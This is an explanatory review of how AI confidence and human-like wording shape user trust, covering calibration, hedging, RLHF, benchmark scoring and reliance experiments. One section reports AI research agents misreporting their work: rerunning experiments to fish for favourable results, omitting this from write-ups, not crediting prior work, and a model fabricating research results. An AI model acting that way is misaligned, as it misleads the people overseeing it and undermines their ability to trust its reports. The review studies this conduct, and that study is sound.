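# How confident and human-like AI presentation affects user trust and safety

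## What does it mean for an AI system to sound confident or human?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate more, one word or piece of a word at a time. Their answers have content, which can be right or wrong, and a manner, which is how sure they sound and how much they read like something a person wrote. Users who can't check the content often have little else to go on, so the manner can determine whether they act on an answer. It can also mislead them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, used phrases like "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

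### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Mauritania. It might answer in any of these ways:

- "It's Nouakchott."
- "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott."
- "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott."
- "There's a 60% chance it's Nouakchott."

All four answers name the same, correct city, but they give different signals about how far to believe it. Linguists use the term epistemic marker for a word or phrase that shows how sure the speaker is. "I'm 100% certain" is a strengthener, which expresses certainty. "I'm not sure, maybe" is a hedge, which expresses uncertainty (some papers call it a weakener). The first answer is a plain statement with no marker, and the last gives a numerical probability.

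In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how a marker of confidence or doubt affects reliance by itself. They took common phrases from the output of 2023 models and showed them to 25 people in the United States, each as the start of an AI's reply to a question about an obscure capital. The reply broke off before the answer, so participants had only the phrase to judge by when they chose between relying on the AI and looking the answer up later. They relied on the AI 96% of the time when the reply began "I'm 100% certain it's" and 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on plain statements nearly as often as on expressions of certainty, so leaving the marker out also encourages reliance.

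Many phrases fall between the extremes. People relied on answers with "I think it's" 44% of the time and on answers with "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, so the same words led some people to rely on the answer and others to look it up. Research on human speech has found even wider variation. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people have used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The stakes also affect how people interpret the word. They take it to mean a higher probability when it describes a risk of deafness than when it describes an equally common risk of insomnia.

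How confident a phrase sounds also depends on the language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest chance of being right that an AI's phrasing seemed to imply. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. The study had at most ten people per language, so the sizes of these differences are rough estimates, but a hedge translated word for word does not reliably keep its strength.

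Stating confidence as a number only partly clarifies how certain a system is. Speakers round, so listeners take "65%" as approximate and "52%" as exact, but an LLM can print either without having calculated the odds. The grammar around a number also affects how people perceive it. Ulmer and colleagues cite a finding that "It is 60% certain" seems more trustworthy, while "I am 60% certain" seems more agreeable and engaging.

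### Calibration and the Brier score

Whether an answer sounds sure is one question; whether it has any business sounding sure is another, and that second question needs many answers to settle. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. For a perfectly calibrated system, among all the answers given at confidence p, a share p is correct:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

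A system that gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, and gets 70 of them right is overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. It would be underconfident if its accuracy exceeded its confidence.

The Brier score puts a price on each answer. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Each of the 70 right answers costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Each of the 30 wrong ones costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is

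0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

Had the system said 70% every time, the same answers would have scored

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap. A system that says "50%" to everything scores exactly 0.25, so the overconfident system in this example does no better, even though it is right more than half the time.

A system that says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated here, but this doesn't help the user much because it gives no idea which 30 answers to distrust. Suppose instead that it says 90% for 50 of the answers, 45 of them right, and 50% for the other 50, 25 of them right. Accuracy is still 70% and calibration is still perfect, but the Brier score falls to 0.17 because the system's confidence now helps separate right answers from wrong ones. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025)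 calls this ability discriminability. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation.

| 100 answers, 70 right | Calibration gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always says 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Says 90% for half, 50% for half | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

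Real systems state many different levels of confidence, so researchers group the answers into bins (80% to 90%, for example), measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This average is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. Both occur in practice. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current LLMs are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

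### Internal, expressed and perceived confidence

So far "confidence" has meant how certain the system says it is. It can also mean a quantity inside the model, or the user's impression of how certain the system is, and the three often differ.

An LLM's internal confidence comes from the probabilities it computes at each step for every candidate for the next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and take the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. Many commercial providers hide these numbers, but researchers can instead ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. Expressed confidence is the confidence conveyed by the words or percentages in the reply, and perceived confidence is how confident the user thinks the model is.

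In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. They recorded the model's internal probability for each answer and had it write an explanation. They then showed people the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In their illustrative example, the model gives answer C an internal probability of 0.46, the reader puts it at 0.95, and the correct answer is A. Participants overestimated the accuracy of the three models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

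"Perceived confidence" can also mean two different things. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the answer was to be correct, while Terranova and colleagues asked how likely the AI seemed to think it was correct. Results from the two kinds of question aren't interchangeable, because a reader can notice that a reply sounds certain without believing it.

Terranova and colleagues compared four measures of confidence across 23 variants of openly available models and found that the best measure differed by question format. On multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement across repeated answers, hedges, and stated percentages. When a subset of the models wrote freely without answer options, hedges did slightly better than internal probabilities, though both did poorly (an expected calibration error of 0.49 against 0.54).

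Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a much starker reversal in games where a person described a puzzle piece and an AI had to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The AI's internal probability for its moves averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the moves were right. When the researchers separately asked for a spread of probabilities over the candidate pieces, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.44 to 0.15. The AI could therefore give a better estimate when asked, but it conveyed little of it to its human partner. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of instructions, and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%.

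### What makes a system seem human

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to things that aren't human, and an anthropomorphic cue is a feature that invites it. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, collected 395 outputs that journalists, researchers and social media users had described as human-like or harmful, and sorted the wording into 19 types. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, found 17 types in ChatGPT's responses. The two lists overlap heavily, and studies of chatbot design add features outside the text. The main cues are these:

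- The first person. "I think" and "my mistake" imply someone doing the thinking. Karami and colleagues count "As an AI language model, I can understand that" as well, although it opens with a disclaimer.
- A name, a face or a voice. The experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) varied whether a chatbot was "David" or "bot#156", and whether its picture was a photograph of a person or an image of a computer.
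- Warmth, including thanks, apologies, encouragement ("Glad you enjoyed it!") and emojis.
- Claimed feelings and experiences. These run from conventional sympathy ("I'm sorry to hear that you're feeling sad") to plain invention, as when Google's Bard described how much better incense became once it had tried the expensive kind.
- Conversational turn-taking: questions back to the user, small talk, a pause before the reply, dots that suggest typing.

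Designers can't predict how human a system will seem by adding up its human-like cues. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which non-verbal cues, such as typing indicators and emoticons, made a chatbot seem less human when they appeared alone, but more human when it also had a name or a chatty style. People also differ in how readily they anthropomorphise. DeVrio and colleagues deliberately kept their list broad, with 19 types of things that can make a system seem human to somebody, but they don't measure how strongly each one does so. Even a system's denial that it is human can have this effect, because "I'm just a language model!" suggests a speaker able to assess itself.

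The same reasoning applies to "I'm not sure". The phrase is a hedge that warns the user the answer may be wrong, but it is also an anthropomorphic cue, because it suggests a mind that has examined what it knows and reached the limit. DeVrio and colleagues point out that this can give users the impression, possibly false, that the system is a good judge of its own limits. A user who believes this will worry only about the hedged answers.

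Ulmer and colleagues think some anthropomorphism is inevitable once people converse with a machine, so they argue that models should imitate human ways of expressing uncertainty, but more consistently. Terranova and colleagues also favour hedges in natural language, but warn that the imitation could further blur the line between human and machine. Models can partly avoid this problem by hedging without "I". In Zhou and colleagues' figures, people relied on answers hedged with "It's not entirely clear, maybe it's" 4% of the time, the same rate as for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". With 25 participants, that is one person in each case, so the result shows only that an impersonal hedge can work as a warning, not which wording works better.

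### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with an answer, such as accepting it or looking it up. The two can differ. For example, an employee who distrusts a tool may still accept its output because the deadline is in an hour.

Whether more reliance is good or bad depends on whether the AI's answer was right. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The percentages in the table come from a follow-up experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, in which 210 people viewed recorded moves from the puzzle game and said how they would respond. The figures are from the condition in which the AI's message described the chosen piece precisely and included a hedge when the move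 was wrong.

| | User accepts | User does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance (74%) | Underreliance (26%) |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance (36%) | Appropriate reliance (64%) |

When people saw the AI's original messages but not the board, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones. Adding hedges produced a large improvement, but the researchers placed them knowing which moves were wrong, and no deployed system has that knowledge. The participants also only said what they would do, rather than doing it.

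How much each kind of error matters depends on the setting. In a hospital, accepting a wrong answer might do far more harm than rejecting a right one, while in a brainstorming session the reverse might be true. In a second set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a game that assigned points to each choice. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong, so players who always relied on the AI ended with zero, as did those who never relied on it. To finish above zero, players had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

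### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of an AI system's manner, such as how confident or warm it sounds, develops late in training. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. Because the scores are based on raters' preferences and not on a check for accuracy, the chatbot can pick up any of those preferences, including a dislike of hedging.

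## Why do AI models answer confidently when they may be wrong?

Raters' dislike of hedging is only part of the answer. Base models make up facts before any rater has seen their output, and developers later compare finished models on tests that mostly give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026; preprint September 2025) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that these two stages explain much of why LLMs hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

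In November 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT first warned that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but this warning did not indicate whether ChatGPT had the information to answer.

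### Errors that begin with next-word training

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make things up even if its training text contains no false statements and includes plenty of "I don't know" responses. Their proof uses the model as a classifier.

Imagine a list of every plausible statement, made up of valid ones (V) and errors (E). To classify a statement, look up the probability that the model would generate it, and call it valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors on the list. Then test this rule on a mixture of half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors. The theorem connects the rule's mistakes to the model's own:

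share of generated text that is wrong ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

A model whose probabilities can't separate valid statements from errors must generate errors. The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Each error appears as a test item with probability 1/(2|E|), but if the model assigns it a probability above the cutoff, the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|.

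The other two terms are usually small. For a birthday, there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to wrong replies is 2/364, or about 0.005. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the cutoff. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a form of calibration, but it concerns how well the model imitates text, not the confidence it states. Next-word training keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

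The misclassification rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text can recognise a misspelling it has never seen, but no pattern links a stranger's name to their birthday. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

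The number of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many facts the model has never seen. It doesn't imply that the model forgets whatever it has seen only once. Alan Turing worked out that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in a text, many others are probably missing from it, and the model has to produce something when a question concerns one of those.

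A language model could answer "I don't know", and a model that always did so would never hallucinate. But next-word training rewards the model for imitating human text, and people write "I don't know" when they themselves lack a fact. Those examples teach the model little about which facts it lacks.

The bound comes from a simplified setting in which each fact has one correct answer and one way to write it. Follow-up experiments that Kalai and colleagues cite largely support the predicted link with one-off facts. The theory also fits the observation that LLMs rarely get capital cities wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. It fits references to books and articles less well, since LLMs have notoriously invented them even though publications also tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause there could be a poor model, one that represents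 the facts badly even though the text contained them. They explain mistakes in counting letters the same way, because LLMs process text in chunks that usually span several letters.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Later training removes many of these errors, and developers have further methods, such as giving the model a search tool or checking whether its answers agree. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist partly because of how developers judge the results. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that has probability p of being right earns, on average,

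p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is better whenever p is above zero, however small it is. A model that answers every question will therefore tend to outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues found a clear case on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows of the table show their results for two OpenAI models, and the last row shows right answers minus wrong answers.

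| SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A developer looking only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, but a user who had no way to check the answers would be much safer with GPT-5-mini.

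Most tests that developers compete on work this way. Of ten influential evaluations that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench, which uses an AI judge to score replies to real user requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, and "I don't know" would probably fall in that range. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

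Adding a calibration test doesn't fix this. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But a model could answer every question wrongly, attach 0% confidence to each answer, and have no calibration error. Its answers would still be false, and some users would ignore the stated confidence.

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If each one loses L points, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when

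p > L/(1 + L)

Call the right-hand side t, the level of confidence at which guessing starts to pay. Rearranging gives the penalty that produces any chosen threshold:

L = t/(1 − t)

Setting t = 0.75 gives a model an incentive to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. At 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. Giving t points for an abstention, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

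This derivation shows what a model would do to maximise its score, but not how much of the hallucination in deployed models comes from competition over test scores. Kalai and colleagues didn't test this by training models under different scoring rules. They say developers use scores throughout development, including to choose training data and algorithms. Developers may also have commercial reasons for keeping a chatbot from sounding unsure.

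### Telling the model how errors count

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add the "open rubric", an evaluation that includes the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 3 and "I don't know" earn nothing. If there is no penalty, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess. A good model should abstain more as the stated penalty rises.

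When the prompt told both OpenAI models to guess freely, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini had been less accurate than o4-mini because it withheld answers, some of which were right.

The researchers also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple fix for hallucination. The model answers twice and says "I don't know" if its answers disagree. They tried this on four models from 2025. Each cell below gives the score without the fix, then with it.

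| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | 1-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The fix lowered all four models' scores on an ordinary accuracy test but raised them when the scoring rule was stated. The gains in the middle column deserve some caution because they come from a different fix. Abstaining can't help when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The last column is the fairer test of whether open rubrics reward abstaining.

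All four models remained overconfident even when they were told the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and without a fix, each model scored below zero, so it would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model could learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions penalties for wrong answers. Their scoring also sorts every reply into right, wrong or no answer, so a hedged reply like "I'd guess 1931" earns the same score as "It's 1931." The incentive to guess can therefore explain why a model answers when it probably shouldn't, but not why the answer sounds so sure.

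### How human feedback discouraged hedging

The best-known evidence on tone comes from Zhou and colleagues, who in 2023 looked for the stage of training at which hedges disappear. They compared three models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, and one that had also gone through RLHF. They asked each to answer multiple-choice questions and express how certain it was. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal from the base versions to the chat versions, but that comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning.

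They then examined an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities, using common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82, and replies with hedges −1.86. A chatbot trained to maximize these scores would learn to leave out both strengtheners and hedges, especially hedges.

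Reward models usually learn by treating the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. On that reading, the gap of 5.89 between a plain statement and a hedge means that the plain statement should win

1/(1 + e^(−5.89)) ≈ 99.7%

of the time. The people whose choices trained the reward model had nothing like so strong a preference. In the preference datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, a difference of about half a percentage point. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

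Annotators didn't favour strengtheners either. These appeared slightly more often in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). So annotators were marking down doubt, not rewarding bold claims of certainty. This is enough to produce a confident tone, because users take plain statements as confident too.

Even the small effect may partly reflect differences in accuracy rather than a dislike of hedging. In the same paper's tests, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. If hedged texts in the preference data were also less accurate, annotators who cared only about quality would have rejected more of them. The reward model's near-certain preference may also be partly due to the short, artificial replies. Leng and colleagues have since found that other reward models can also favour high stated confidence regardless of answer quality.

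Zhou and colleagues accessed the models between June and November 2023, and developers have changed their training several times since. The study shows how feedback training can turn a weak human preference into a strong preference in a model, but it doesn't show how much today's models hedge.

### AI judges that mark down hedged answers

Human feedback is expensive, so developers and researchers often use an LLM to grade answers instead. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark to test whether these judges grade the content or the tone. For its question-answering part, the researchers took 2,000 answers that people had already marked right or wrong, and made versions with a strengthener, a hedge or neither. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version, and had to mark the answer right or wrong.

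AI judges were more likely to reject a correct answer if it contained a hedge. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no marker of certainty or doubt, but only 73.7% when they had a hedge. For the small model Llama-3-8B, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Both judges also became better at rejecting wrong answers when those were hedged, so hedges didn't simply make them less accurate overall. The judges treated doubt as a sign of error, even with the correct answer available to them.

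Other judges did much better. Llama-3-70B dropped by only 3 points, and GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more correct answers when they contained a hedge (88.5% against 86.5%). But Llama-3-70B was far less consistent without a reference answer. When it compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. With hedges added to GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 22.8%. A leaderboard that used this judge would rank GPT-4o well below the weaker model because its answers sounded less sure.

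Hedging hardly affected people in the same kind of test. Nine annotators, working from reference answers, judged plain answers with 87.3% accuracy and hedged ones with 87.0%. Zhou and colleagues found that annotators for preference datasets were biased against hedges, but those annotators were choosing the text they liked better, while EMBER's were checking answers against a key. Hedges may put people off mainly when they have no quick way to check the content.

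The five judges date from 2023 and 2024, and larger models were generally less sensitive to markers, so current judges may be less biased. A judge that still has the bias could pass it on to a chatbot that learns from its scores, because the chatbot would lose points for an honest "I'm not certain, but" even when its answer was right.

### Confident errors in current models

Several test-makers now penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) justify the penalty much as Kalai and colleagues do, by arguing that most benchmarks reward guessing. Their main score, the AA-Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and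 refusals leave it unchanged. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. This corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, under which a model gains on average by answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

Scores have risen quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 because it gave fewer wrong answers than Grok 4, which got more questions right. By early September 2026, the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 44, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Models had also learned more facts. The highest accuracy on the leaderboard rose from 57% in April to 67% in September.

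The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis defines it as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

so right answers don't count at all. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer on the questions it didn't get right.

The two figures can be far apart, as they are for Claude Fable 5.1. It was the most accurate model, with 67% of the questions right. Its index of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and answered the other 9% partly or not at all. Of the questions it didn't get right, it therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly 73% (24/33), which is its hallucination rate.

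Accuracy and the hallucination rate only make sense together, because the rate can rise even when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.1 had answered the remaining 9% correctly, its hallucination rate would have risen to 100% without any additional errors. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. A model can achieve this by declining almost everything it doesn't know, which makes it safe but not necessarily useful.

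News coverage has already blurred the difference. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes an unreleased Google model as hallucinating on 4.2% of factual questions, the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% right. If the 4.2% is the benchmark's own rate, it applies only to the questions the model didn't get right, so the model answered at most about 2.3% of all questions incorrectly. That would be a large improvement on the September leaders, but the figure is secondhand and comes from a revised version of the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected others, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

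The questions are deliberately hard, so these percentages are evidence of what models do at the limits of their knowledge, not error rates for everyday use. Some models still guess a great deal when they don't know the answer, even though the top models now know far more than those of a year earlier.

Scoring has begun to change in the direction that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The October update to Artificial Analysis's main index, which combines many tests, gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) went further with its Decision Index, which tests how models choose between options. Right answers score between 50 and 100 and wrong ones between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence, so a confident wrong answer scores lower than a hesitant one. Two of the index's tests also let the model choose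 "I don't know", phrased in ten different ways.

### Agents that overstate their own results

AI systems increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks alone and reporting back at the end. A report can give a false impression even if every sentence in it is true, and abstaining on individual facts wouldn't prevent that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives an example from a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method for language models as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the published method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time to run experiments.

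GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its method's slowness, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Their write-ups suggested better results. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The agents' transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out.

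Both write-ups also described their mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms had little effect. They barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, scored higher by partly rebuilding that method and didn't mention where the idea came from.

Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result by hand, which used up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save. These findings are early and come from a single research problem, but OpenAI had seen something similar in its own tests of GPT-5.6. In July 2026 the trade publication R&D World reported that the company's safety report had acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

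## Do people rely on AI more when it sounds certain?

In Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, people relied on an AI only slightly more when it sounded certain than when it simply answered, but much less when it sounded unsure. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI's reply. They relied on the AI 89% of the time when the reply began with an expression of certainty, 86% when it expressed neither certainty nor doubt, and 10% when it began with an expression of doubt.

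Those participants never found out whether the AI was right. People who use a system for weeks can learn how much to trust it, so the researchers also tested what happens when users get feedback.

### A trivia game with an AI called Marvin

Three new groups of 25 people each played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. In each round, a player saw a question about an obscure capital along with Marvin's answer, and chose to rely on that answer or look it up later. The game then showed whether Marvin had been right. Players who relied on Marvin's answer gained a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, while those who chose to look it up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong but plausible, because each named the country's largest city other than the capital.

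The groups differed only in how Marvin expressed confidence:

- In the calibrated setting, Marvin used strengtheners with right answers and hedges with wrong ones.
- In the overconfident setting, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds came with strengtheners. The last 30 rounds were calibrated.
- In the underconfident setting, five right answers in the first 20 rounds came with hedges. The last 30 rounds were again calibrated.

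The table shows how often players made the right choice, which meant relying on Marvin when it was right and looking the answer up when it was wrong.

| Setting | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Players in the calibrated setting averaged 97% over the whole game. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of answers worded with certainty and about 1% of those worded with uncertainty.

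In either miscalibrated setting, a player who trusted every marker would have chosen correctly in 15 of the first 20 rounds (75%) and in all of the last 30. The overconfident group did about as well as this at first. They accepted 73% of the confident wrong answers, since they rarely knew the capitals themselves. But they still chose wrongly 14% of the time in the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's markers had become completely reliable. The underconfident group did worse at first and then recovered almost completely.

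The scoring may explain part of this difference. A player who believed a confident wrong answer lost a point, while a player who looked up a hedged right answer only missed the chance to gain one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users form an impression of a system early and find that impression harder to correct after the system has been overconfident.

With 25 people per group, some of these results are much firmer than others. The gap between 86% for plain statements and 10% for hedges is too large to be explained by chance differences in who took part. The 73% is less certain because it comes from 125 decisions, five from each player. If those decisions were all independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, but decisions by the same person aren't independent, so the real margin is probably wider.

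The incomplete recovery is harder to interpret, because a few players could account for it. Suppose six of the 25 stopped believing Marvin and looked up every answer, which would make them right about half the time, while the other 19 scored 98%. The group would average about 86%, as the real group did, even though three-quarters of its players had recovered fully. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't paying attention, but this could have removed some of the people most misled by the overconfident answers.

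Players' pay didn't depend on their points, and choosing to look up an answer took no effort because they never actually had to look it up. Someone at work who would have to spend ten minutes checking might well accept hedged answers more often than these players did.

### Slow recovery after confident errors

In a larger experiment, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) also found lasting effects. For *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, they collected about 18,000 bets on the answers of a simulated AI. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers. Participants saw each answer with a percentage confidence, judged whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome.

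One group saw only calibrated answers. Another saw ten calibrated answers, then five wrong ones with stated confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more calibrated ones. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the first.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The bets and judgements below come from the questions after the errors, and the earnings are totals from the 19th question onwards.

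| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

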